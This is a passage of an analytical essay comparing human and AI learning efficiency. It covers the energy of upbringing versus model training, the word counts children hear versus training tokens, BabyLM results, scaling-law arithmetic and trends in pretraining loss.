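Human training has failed runs too, at least for rare skills. In a LessWrong discussion, one participant argued that producing a single Go world champion takes tens of thousands of children in full-time Go schools, almost all of whom fall short. Ten thousand brains use 35 gigawatt-hours by age 20, close to Zador and colleagues' figure for a frontier model. Another participant replied that the children also learn to cook, file taxes and see in three dimensions. This objection is fair, because most of the energy that went into raising them was not wasted. Still,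 the example shows that the energy used in one upbringing understates what it takes to produce the very best human performance.

Patel's point about spreading the cost of training over many users applies to energy too. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026. If a model that took 310 gigawatt-hours to train had a billion users, each user's share would be 310 watt-hours, as much as a brain uses in 15.5 hours. Ostrovsky estimates that a short message to a free chatbot takes 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A brain uses that much in less than two minutes.

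Dividing by users makes the model look too efficient, though, because each user gets only a small part of a worker's output from it. It would be fairer to divide by the amount of work done. For someone who works for 40 years after a 20-year upbringing, the brain energy used in growing up comes to about 88 kilowatt-hours per year of work. A company that replaces a 310-gigawatt-hour model every six months spends 620 gigawatt-hours a year on training. To match the 88 kilowatt-hours, the model would have to do the work of 7 million full-time employees. With a billion weekly users, that is 17 minutes of human work per user each week, or more than an hour if the training energy includes experiments and failed runs. Many users probably get that much from a chatbot. The gap in learning energy can therefore disappear for a very popular model, but remain in full for a model that learns a skill only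 a few people need.

### Altman's comparison

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a version of this argument in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, when an interviewer asked about AI's electricity use. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*, quotes him as saying that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human", citing 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time. Altman also counted the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. He said the fair comparison is between a person and a trained model answering a question, and that AI has "probably" caught up on that basis. A week earlier, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had compared AI training to human evolution and everyday learning, according to Kritik Bakış's *Sam Altman Is Losing His Grip on Humanity* (2026).

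Some critics objected to the comparison itself. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026) reports that Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist of the Indian software company Zoho, did not want technology equated with human beings. People don't raise children in order to get questions answered, so the energy in a child's food is not simply energy spent on producing a worker. This moral objection doesn't affect the arithmetic, but it is a good reason not to use the arithmetic to argue for replacing people.

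TweakTown's *OpenAI boss says AI is energy efficient* accused Altman of inconsistency for counting a person's whole upbringing but not the model's training. His wording leaves some doubt about whether he meant to include the upbringing in the final comparison. If he left out both upbringing and training, the figures support him for short answers, since 0.34 watt-hours is about what a brain uses in a minute, but not for every long agent run. If he included both, the result depends on how many people use the model, as it does for the 310-gigawatt-hour example. Counting evolution doesn't change the comparison, because models learn from text that people wrote and so depend on the same 100 billion ancestors.

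### Where chips lose energy

Most of a chip's disadvantage comes from fetching parameters from a separate memory, whereas a synapse both stores and computes. To produce one token with a model of 10 billion one-byte parameters, an Nvidia H100 must read all 10 gigabytes from memory. At 3.3 terabytes a second, this takes 3 milliseconds, during which the chip, drawing 700 watts, uses 2.1 joules.

Operators reduce this by *batching*, which means answering many users at once so that each parameter, once fetched, serves all of them. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token with a simple formula:

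energy per token = m + k ÷ b

Here k is the energy for reading the parameters once, b is the number of users in the batch, and m is the energy for each user's own calculations. With 100 users, the 2.1 joules for reading the parameters fall to 0.021 joules per user, but everyone waits a little longer for each token.

A brain thinks for one person at a time, without delay, and needs no batching. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that its synapses hold 59 to 590 terabytes, at least 200 times as much as the largest AI chip he surveyed. An AI system that served only one person, such as a robot with its own computer, would lose most of the benefit of batching. On the H100's figures, reading a trillion parameters for a single user would take about 210 joules per token. At two tokens per word, that is 420 joules per word, 70 times what a brain uses to speak one. The favourable figures for chatbots therefore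 apply to data centres, and are a poor guide to the energy use of machines that have to work alone.

Dense arithmetic is another source of waste. A standard transformer multiplies by every parameter for every token, even those that don't matter for that token. A typical neuron saves energy by firing only once every 1.4 seconds, though it receives about 4,200 signals a second. Engineers have partly copied this sparse activity. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses only 49 billion of its parameters for each token, which would lower the reading energy for a single user to about 20 joules per word, but the other parameters must still sit in powered memory.

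A chip also has a clock signal that switches circuits billions of times a second even when their inputs have not changed, whereas a neuron sends a signal only when there is information to pass on. This saves the brain less energy than it might seem, because the brain uses nearly as much energy at rest as during mental tasks.

Zador adds in The Transmitter that brains tolerate errors. Up to 90% of the spikes that reach a synapse fail to release any chemical signal, and the brain still works, whereas a chip needs extra energy to make every bit reliable. Ostrovsky writes that less than half the power in an AI data centre goes to the chips, and that cooling takes much of the rest. The brain has a similar overhead, since the rest of the body uses four times as much power as the brain, although the body also does much more than support it.

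### What low-energy hardware has done

*Neuromorphic* chips imitate some of these features of the brain. Intel's Loihi 2, for example, runs networks of artificial neurons that send spikes, and computes only when a spike arrives. Zador and colleagues call the energy savings substantial for networks in which few neurons are active at once. They warn that wider use will need algorithms designed for these chips from the start, because pruned versions of ordinary dense networks don't suit the chips well.

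Tests on practical tasks have shown real energy savings, but on a modest scale. In 2025, researchers ran a language model with 370 million parameters on Loihi 2 and reported that it used about half as much energy as a comparable transformer on a small Nvidia processor for portable devices. IBM's NorthPole chip doesn't use spikes but keeps all its memory beside its arithmetic units. In tests that IBM published in 2023, it labelled about 25 times as many photographs per joule as a graphics processor made with similar technology. But NorthPole holds only about 200 megabytes, so a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would need about 5,000 chips.

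Neither result shows that such hardware could run a frontier model on anything close to the power a brain uses. In their roadmap, Zador and colleagues put running translated high-precision AI models on neuromorphic chips five to ten years away. Olin-Ammentorp, who favours brain-inspired hardware, argues that its designers should stop competing on energy per operation, where the large chip companies are already improving quickly. He thinks they should instead work on dense, cheap memory next to the processor, learning during use, and avoiding conversions between analogue and digital signals.

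Conventional hardware can already do some skilled work on very little power. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, the machine drew less than 20 watts in runs where an agent adjusted a circuit's settings, because it spent most of the time waiting for the simulator to check the agent's work.

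## How large the data gap is, and what models learn from a child's share of language

The words a child hears are easier to count than a brain's operations, because a researcher can record them with a microphone in the child's home. It is harder to tell how much the gap in word counts between people and models matters. Models trained on about as many words as a child hears learn some parts of language almost as well as people do, and others hardly at all.

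### Counting words

In 2023, Frank, a psychologist at Stanford University, used a million words a month as a rough upper limit on the speech around a child, and 100,000 a month for children who hear little language. Someone who reads two or three books a week adds about 10 million words a year.

| Learner | Words or tokens |
|---|---|
| Five-year-old | 6 million to 60 million |
| 20-year-old, speech only | 30 million to 200 million |
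| 20-year-old who reads a lot | up to 400 million |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 500 billion |
| Chinchilla, a DeepMind model (2022) | 1 trillion |
| Largest models of 2026 | 10 trillion to over 100 trillion (guess) |

Frank concluded that the gap was three to five orders of magnitude. GPT-3 was trained on about 1,250 times as many words as the keenest reader takes in, and Chinchilla on about 170,000 times as many as a five-year-old who hears little. Training sets have since grown at least tenfold. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens gets 25,000 times the keenest reader's input, and one trained on 100 trillion gets 17 million times the five-year-old's.

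In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears and sees 2,000 words an hour. Over 18 years of 16-hour days, that comes to

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words.

Patel rounds this to 200 million and compares it with tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens has seen 50,000 times as many words as the person, and one trained on 200 trillion has seen a million times as many. Patel's "close to a million fold" is therefore at the top of the range. But his figure amounts to almost a million words a month, which is Frank's upper limit, so the gap would be up to ten times wider for someone who grew up hearing little language.

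Home recordings fit these estimates. For *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) recorded 15 American families for 12 to 14 hours a day over most of their children's first 1,000 days. One child heard roughly 10 million words a year, close to Frank's upper limit.

*Brains over Bots* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, estimates that a person learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At a million words a month, a person would take in 1.1 trillion words in that time, about as many as Chinchilla was trained on. At the same pace, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion training tokens would take a person more than two million years.

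### Counting what the senses take in

Counting everything a child sees, hears and touches can shrink the gap or reverse it. If a person takes in 100 billion tokens of experience by adulthood, which is within Patel's range, the ratio of a model's data to a person's falls to between 100 and 2,000. By Knoche's count of the bits carried by the optic nerves, a 12-year-old has received 15 times as much data as a model trained on 40 trillion tokens.

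These answers differ so much because sight has no natural unit. Suppose a vision model turns each video frame into 256 tokens. At one frame a second, 18 years of waking life comes to about 97 billion tokens. At 24 frames a second it comes to 2.3 trillion, although the extra frames show almost nothing new. Text is much denser because a writer has already chosen what to record, so one sentence about steam can teach a child something that an hour of watching a kettle might not.

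The word count is therefore a better guide to how efficiently people learn language, especially since people born blind learn to speak without visual data. For a skill like driving, hours of experience are a better unit.

### The BabyLM challenge

Researchers can also train a model on about as many words as a child hears and test what it learns. Since 2023, the BabyLM challenge has invited teams to train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) traces these limits to an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. At the higher rate, a child would hear 100 million words by about age 14.

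The organisers supply a set of texts, but teams can use their own. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 29% of the standard 100 million words came from conversations with young children. The rest included film subtitles, children's stories and simple encyclopaedia articles.

| Year | Winner on language tasks | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ELC-BERT | Each layer of the network can draw on all the earlier layers |
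| 2024 | GPT-BERT | The model learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones |
| 2025, 100 million words | Simple Diffusion | The model restores text with varying numbers of words missing |
| 2025, 10 million words | AMLM-Hard-Decay | Training hides the words that the model finds hardest to predict |

All four winners learned by filling in missing words, using the text on both sides of each gap, whereas chatbots learn only to predict the next word. This difference in training can improve results more than a tenfold increase in data. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that on a standard grammar test, ELC-BERT scored 80% after training on 10 million words, while GPT-2, an ordinary next-word predictor, scored 75% after training on 100 million.

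Progress since 2024 has been slow. In 2025 the organisers limited entries to about ten passes through their training text and retrained GPT-BERT under that limit. In the larger track, its best version averaged 63.0 on the language tasks, ahead of the new winner's 58.4. In the smaller track, the new winner beat it narrowly, by 58.3 to 57.3. When Bazin and colleagues reviewed the field in September 2026, GPT-BERT still had the best grammar scores they found. A contest for Chinese, *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), attracted 18 teams, and the best entry scored 61.0 on language understanding.

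Larger models also contributed indirectly to GPT-BERT's training. A third of its 2024 training text came from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks and stories that another language model wrote. Only about a tenth of the training text was speech to children.

### What a model knows after 100 million words

The grammar test, BLiMP, consists of sentence pairs such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-BERT scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%, and the majority vote of 20 people is right 96% of the time.

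Charpentier and colleagues found that some 2025 entries did about as well on this test as a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, which had trained on trillions of words. So for grammar of this kind, a huge amount of extra text adds little.

The small models do much worse on rarer constructions. To turn "the boy who is smiling is tall" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A learner who moved the first one would say "Is the boy who smiling is tall?" Models trained on conversations with children failed to learn the correct rule. GPT-2 models trained on up to 50 million words did hardly better than chance on question-formation tests. Bazin and colleagues cite evidence that children have adult-like syntax by age five, after hearing about 50 million words.

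Small models also do poorly on tests of world knowledge. In one test, the model must pick which of two sentences fits a simple situation, and in 2025 every entry scored below 60%, where guessing gives 50%. Another study from the 2025 workshop tested whether models can detect answers that are irrelevant or leave out too much, and models trained on 100 million words did far worse than children.

These results bear on an old dispute about whether children are born with knowledge of grammar. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that they must be, because the speech they hear is consistent with many possible grammars, yet they all settle on the right one. Wilcox (2025), a paper by the BabyLM organisers, concludes that models can learn robust generalisations from a human amount of text, though not yet in a plausibly human way. Bazin and colleagues reply that Chomsky's argument has not been refuted,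 because the models fail on questions. They add that these failures don't prove him right, since a better learning method might succeed without any inborn grammar.

The models also get more practice than their word limit suggests. Ten passes through 100 million words amount to a billion words of reading, while a child hears most sentences once. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) accept that children may learn again from their memories, but consider hundreds of repetitions implausible. They do not limit computation, partly because they doubt that the entries use more than a child's brain does.

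### Learning from one child's recordings

Other researchers have trained models on what one child saw and heard. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University used 61 hours of video from a head-mounted camera that a boy called Sam wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. That is about 1% of his waking hours in that period, assuming he was awake 11 hours a day.

The researchers paired 37,486 transcribed utterances with video frames recorded at the same time. One network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each utterance. Training made the two lists more alike when the frame and utterance were paired, and less alike when they were not. Over many examples, the word "ball" came to match images of balls, because balls were often in view when a parent said it.

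To test the model, the researchers gave it a word and four frames, only one of which showed the right object. According to Popular Science's *How a baby with a headcam taught AI to learn words*, it chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The student newspaper Washington Square News (2024) reports that it did best on things that appeared often in the recordings, such as apples and cribs, and did poorly on knives. It did less well on pictures of 64 kinds of object from outside the recordings.

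*On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (Vong and Lake, 2025) extended the experiment to all three children in the same collection of recordings, using more than 500 hours of video with automatic transcripts. A separate model for each child learned to match words with objects. The results depended more on which child's recordings the model used than on the choice of network, which made only a modest difference.

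These models start with an advantage, because a transcript shows where each word begins and ends. Raviv and colleagues trained their models on sound alone. To remove background noise, they transcribed the recordings from eight of the homes and had a speech synthesiser read the transcripts aloud. One network learned to divide the sound into units of 20 milliseconds, and another learned to predict the next unit. The researchers counted a word as learned once the model had predicted its sounds confidently in at least 15 places.

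The model trained on data from a child referred to as Coral learned to distinguish 38 of the 39 English speech sounds. By 24 months of training, it had learned nearly all of the 649 words on a standard checklist that parents use to record a child's vocabulary. Across the eight children, the model and the child reached each vocabulary milestone an average of 22 days apart.

That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers tuned the learning rate, the amount of repetition and the frequency of updates separately for each child. The two measures of vocabulary also differ. A parent ticks "dog" when the child understands the word, but a model can predict the word's sound without having learned what it means.

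The experiment is more informative about how much speech this kind of model needs. With 30% of Coral's daily speech, the model learned only 80 of the 649 words. With 10%, or slightly less than an hour a day, it learned none, even after several hundred hours in total. Vong's model learned from far less, but it had transcripts and pictures, and its test was easier.

To learn well, the model also had to be trained again on recent speech at the end of each day, for a total of 25 to 30 exposures. This repetition turned Coral's roughly 20 million words in two years into at least 500 million words of practice, more than twice what Patel estimates a person encounters by adulthood. Raviv and colleagues compare it to the way a sleeping brain replays memories. If children do something similar, counting the words they hear underestimates how much practice they get.

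### Children learn faster as they go

Counting words also hides how a child's learning changes with age. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while an older child may repeat "ibex" the day after hearing it a few times at the zoo. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, measured this change using vocabulary checklists for 1,841 children who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a particular word grow in proportion to

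(age)^κ

where κ measures how quickly learning speeds up. If every hour of speech taught a child equally much, κ would be 1. The odds would then rise by a fifth between 20 and 24 months, because the child's age does. Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Even at 10.6, the odds rise about sevenfold in those four months.

He then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. The models' κ stayed close to 1, meaning they learned each word at a steady rate regardless of how many they already knew. This could explain much of the data gap, because a child's advantage would grow with every month of learning.

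Part of the explanation may be that children's brains mature. Frank and Zettersten (2026), in *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood*, combined many studies and found that children's word recognition keeps improving from infancy to age five. This improvement is closely correlated with vocabulary size. Children also use the words they know to work out new ones. A child who knows "eat" and "spoon" can guess much about "porridge" from one sentence.

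Frank's evidence comes from parents' reports and from fitting curves, so it doesn't show which of these causes matters most. His result also seems to conflict with the models of Raviv and colleagues, whose vocabulary growth sped up much as children's does. But the researchers deliberately slowed word learning in the early months, which may have produced some of the acceleration.

### Senses, company and curiosity

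Caroline Rowland of the Max Planck Institute and colleagues argue in a 2025 framework that children learn quickly because of how they learn, not how much information they receive. A baby who starts to crawl can reach a new toy, and a baby who points at it may prompt a parent to name it. The child then hears the word while looking at the toy, holding it and interested in it. A language model, by contrast, gets a fixed supply of text unconnected to anything it is doing.

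Researchers have tested parts of this explanation on machines, with mixed results. Adding pictures has not yet helped in BabyLM, where, according to Gul and colleagues, no entry trained on both images and text beat the organisers' own models. But captioned photographs are a poor substitute for handling a toy, and Charpentier and colleagues suspect that the image data they supplied held the entries back. Vong's experiments show that pictures can teach a model what some nouns refer to, but they do not show that pictures reduce the number of words a model needs to learn grammar.

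Training with conversation has worked only slightly better. In the winning entry of BabyLM's 2025 interaction track, a small model completed stories and a Llama model graded them for coherence, readability and creativity. The small model averaged 54.4 on the language tasks, compared with 54.1 for the organisers' interactive model and 63.0 for GPT-BERT, which learned from text alone. Grades from another program are very different from a parent's replies, so this is weak evidence against the importance of social interaction in learning language.

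The simpler language that adults use with children doesn't seem to help models either. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 scored the same on BLiMP after training on 4.3 million words of conversation with children as it did after training on as much text from Wikipedia. The evidence on whether such language helps children is mixed. Tsimane children in Bolivia hear very little speech addressed to them, but studies of children learning English find that speech addressed to them helps more than speech they overhear.

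Choosing what to attend to has the best experimental support of the three, though the gains are small. Teams have often tried ordering the training text from easy to hard, with no consistent benefit. Basing training on the model's mistakes works better. AMLM-Hard-Decay gained its one-point lead over GPT-BERT in the smaller track by focusing training on words the model could not yet predict. But the method could only select words already in the training text, whereas a child can point at something new and ask what it is.

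### Three different gaps

The size of the data gap also depends on the kind of learning being compared, and the million-fold ratio is misleading for learning a first language. A model that has read twice as many words as a five-year-old has heard, with repetition, comes close to people on common points of grammar. Frontier models can also form questions correctly and hold a sensible conversation, but they train on so much text about other things that the total doesn't show how much these abilities require.

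Patel's comparison concerns an educated person learning a new skill, and it gives a different gap. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a student learns a bookkeeping method by doing 100 exercises twice each, while a model makes 500 attempts at each of 10,000 exercises. The student makes 200 attempts and the model makes 5 million, or 25,000 times as many. A better method of learning a first language from few words would not necessarily close this kind of gap.

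Knoche points out that the data gap can almost disappear when a large model learns from examples in its prompt. But the model can do this only after extensive training. Charpentier and colleagues cite research showing that the circuits this ability depends on, which find an earlier pattern in the text and continue it, form after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, about 40 to 800 times as many words as a five-year-old has heard. BabyLM models never reach that point and cannot reliably learn from a prompt. Frank notes that, by contrast, even children who hear little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

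Examples in a prompt may also bring out what a model already knows more than they teach it anything new. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) trained models on 88 billion tokens of text limited to what American children learn by about age 11. That is more than 600 times as many words as Frank's upper limit for a child of that age. Examples in the prompt helped the models with the kind of schoolwork they had trained on, but did not meaningfully improve their performance on more advanced material. The largest of these models had only 5 billion parameters, so frontier models may be able to learn more from such examples.

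## How fast efficiency is improving

The simplest way to make a network learn more from the same text is to make it larger. In 2022, DeepMind researchers published the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that relates a language model's error to its size and the amount of its training data. We can use it to estimate how much a larger model could reduce error with the same data.

### What a larger network could save

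The law is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, or the model's average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain however large the model and its dataset were, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the third is that from its limited data. DeepMind's fit gave α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, so ten times as much data cuts the third term by almost half.

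Training takes computation roughly in proportion to N × D. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore double the data only by halving the network. The best split is the one where a 1% increase in N would reduce the loss by as much as a 1% increase in D, which happens when

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

At that point the size term is β/α times the data term, so the two together come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. An infinitely large network has no size term. It could reach the same loss with a smaller dataset D′, where

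B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.

Solving for the saving in data gives

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.82^3.57 ≈ 8.5.

Patel's factor of about ten in *The data black hole at the center of AI* comes from this calculation. Models learn from 50,000 to a million times as many words as people do, and the saving in data would reduce that to between 6,000 and 120,000 times. The result changes little with the exact constants. Researchers at Epoch AI refitted the law in 2024 and got exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, which give a saving of a factor of 7.

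The starting point matters more. The derivation assumes that the developer split the budget optimally for training, but companies make their models smaller than that because small models cost less to run. According to *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), frontier models are "overtrained" on up to 100 times as much text as the law recommends for their size. For a model at that upper limit, the size term is about three times the data term, and the same reasoning gives a saving of about 140 times. Most of this saving comes from no longer using extra text to make up for a small network. It would still leave a gap of 360 to 7,000 times, so Patel's conclusion holds, although his factor of ten is too low for the models he describes.

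The formula could be wrong in either direction. DeepMind fitted it to networks of up to 16 billion parameters, so applying it to an infinitely large network is a big extrapolation, and a huge network trained on little text may memorise the text. The formula also assumes that the model is trained on each token about once, and a method that learned more from repeated reading would have different constants.

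Loss is also an odd standard for comparing machines with people. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people are worse than even small language models at guessing the next token. People's advantage is in what they can do after reading little, which the formula doesn't measure.

### Training on a fixed amount of text

In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford University fixed the training text at 200 million tokens and put no limit on computation. Repeating the text and enlarging the network helped at first, but eventually the networks began to memorise it. The researchers prevented this with weight decay, a standard technique that pulls every parameter towards zero, and the best setting was 30 times stronger than usual. They also trained several networks separately and averaged their predictions, which helps because the networks tend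 to make different mistakes.

Extrapolating to an unlimited number of networks of unlimited size, Kim and colleagues estimated that their combined method would match their baseline with 5.17 times less data. A single network an eighth of the group's size, trained to imitate the group, kept 83% of the benefit of averaging, so users would not have to run all the networks. When the researchers trained an existing model further on mathematical text, their methods matched ordinary training with 17.5 times less data.

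In 2026 the research group Q Labs began NanoGPT Slowrun, a public contest that allows entrants 100 million training tokens and unlimited computation. Within weeks, a group of networks trained on those 100 million tokens did as well as an ordinary model trained on a billion, a saving in data of about ten times. The networks had 18 billion parameters in total, or 180 for every training token, whereas Chinchilla had one parameter for every 20 tokens.

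These gains in sample efficiency came quickly once people looked for them, and they fit Knoche's expectation that learning from less data will take more computation. But part of each gain comes from using larger networks, so it would be wrong to multiply it by the 8.5 from the scaling law. The experiments are also tiny, and nobody has published a test at close to the size of a frontier model, though Kim and colleagues' scaling laws predict that the gain would persist with more text. A model that learns as much from 100 million tokens as others learn from a billion still knows far less than a teenager who has heard a similar number of words.

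### Better text and better recipes

Most measured progress in pretraining is of a different kind. Patel and Han tried to measure how much of it came from better training text and how much from better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public text dataset and a published recipe, meaning a network design and training method. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and dataset, using at most 10¹⁹ FLOP each, and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions.

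At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better text raised efficiency 12.0-fold, and six years of better recipes raised it 3.7-fold. The two effects hardly depended on each other, and adding them explained 88% of the variation in scores. If they are independent, the combined gain is about 44-fold over six years, or roughly 1.9-fold a year.

Both figures measure compute efficiency. A gain of 12 means that a model trained on the newer text reached the same score with a twelfth of the computation. The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. UltraFineWeb, one of the newest collections, contains pages that a trained classifier picked from scrapes of the whole internet as most likely to improve a model. Better text lets a model learn faster without making it a better learner, and the model doesn't do the work of selecting that text.

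The gain from recipes is better evidence about the learner, though it doesn't measure sample efficiency either. A design that halves the work per token, for example, halves the computation without saving any data. Even if the whole 3.7-fold gain had come from needing less data, sample efficiency would have improved by only 24% a year.

Patel and Han warn against applying their numbers to the largest models, which use about a hundred million times as much computation as their experiments did. Carefully chosen text helps a small network a lot because the network has little capacity, but a large one may do better with everything available, because strict filtering leaves so little text that the model has to read it dozens of times. They also think recipes mattered mainly by making larger training runs possible, since big networks tend to become unstable or run out of memory. Their study did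 not test synthetic text, which the leading companies use widely.

Some improvements help large models more than small ones, so the measured rate of progress depends on the scale at which methods are compared. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with a hypothetical example. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the new methods look about three times as efficient. But if the company had tried the new methods at the 2025 scale, the old ones might have needed only 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result, which would make the new methods 2.5 times as efficient. The rest of the apparent gain came from using more compute.

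Davidson has heard rumours of tenfold yearly efficiency gains inside AI companies, and guesses that they come from the first method. In an older study of published models, Epoch AI found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, an efficiency gain of 2.8 times a year. All these rates refer to computation.

### The record of pretraining loss

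The best evidence about the largest models comes from the companies that build them. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on code the models had not seen in training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that developers should use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards.

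The unit is log-perplexity, the same quantity as L in the scaling law. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token in the test text, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

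In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's 13 models for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. At the new rate, loss could fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

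However, OpenAI may only have been catching up. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to improve with GPT-5.3. A LessWrong contributor argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and trained several larger models in quick succession. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms.

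If that is right, the long-run average is a better guide than the recent slope. A fall from 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.76 by late 2026 averages about 0.04 a year, roughly twice the old rate and a quarter of the new one. gw doesn't claim to have proved this explanation, but it requires fewer assumptions than a sudden change in how well models learn. Because a company can catch up only once, a few more months of data should help to settle the question.

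The measurement may also be unreliable. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published scores may not be adjusted for this. The test set is also small. Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

Anthropic's own curve, published on 4 December, also shows loss falling over time. Kaplan (2026) cautions in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that even among open models with the same loss, scores on such an index have risen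 about half as fast as the best open models' scores.

The capability indexes also show no sharp bend in 2026. METR hypothesizes that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

These results don't show whether the models have become better at learning from data, because both companies plot loss against the date. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's scores plotted against training computation, but even that wouldn't be enough, since measuring sample efficiency requires knowing how many different tokens each model saw. A model that reached 0.76 by training on a hundred times as much text would appear at the same point as one that learned more from each page. OpenAI's test text also comes from its own codebase, so putting more code in the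 training mix could lower the score.

### Energy per operation and per answer

Chips improve more steadily. Epoch AI has estimated that leading AI chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, which doubles their FLOP per joule about every two years. Nvidia's figures give a slower rate of roughly 26% a year at a fixed precision of 16 bits, from about 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP per joule for the A100 of 2020 to about 4 × 10¹² for the B200 of 2024. Chips have gained the rest partly by using shorter numbers, but those gains will soon run out because a 4-bit number can be halved only twice more.

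The time needed to close a gap at a constant rate is

years = ln(gap) ÷ ln(yearly improvement).

At the realistic rate of 10¹² FLOP per joule, chips are about 50 times less efficient than Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. If their efficiency improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, they would catch up in 11.6 years, or about 2038. At 1.26 a year, it would take about 17 years. The range of Carlsmith's estimates matters more than the choice between these rates of improvement. Chips have already passed the brain at the low end of the range, but at the high end they are 5,000 times behind and would need until about 2052 to catch up. Conventional technology probably couldn't close that larger gap, since Epoch AI expects it to improve only about another 200-fold.

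The energy used for a given piece of work can fall much faster, because better software reduces the number of operations. Google reported that the energy used by its median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. A drop that large must include one-time savings, such as keeping chips busier. Price data cover more models. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, they attribute about a 3-fold fall each year to better algorithms.

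These rates measure how quickly the same work gets cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that developers achieved much of the recent progress by using more expensive models. A company that can answer the same questions with a tenth of the energy may use the energy it saves to answer harder ones.

### Efficiency on unfamiliar tasks

Chollet's ARC tests come closer to measuring how well a system copes with something new. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the first version in December 2024, using 172 times as much computation as in its lower-compute setting. ARC Prize later estimated the cost of the higher-compute run at about $4,500 per puzzle. A year after o3's result, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle, about 1/390 of the cost.

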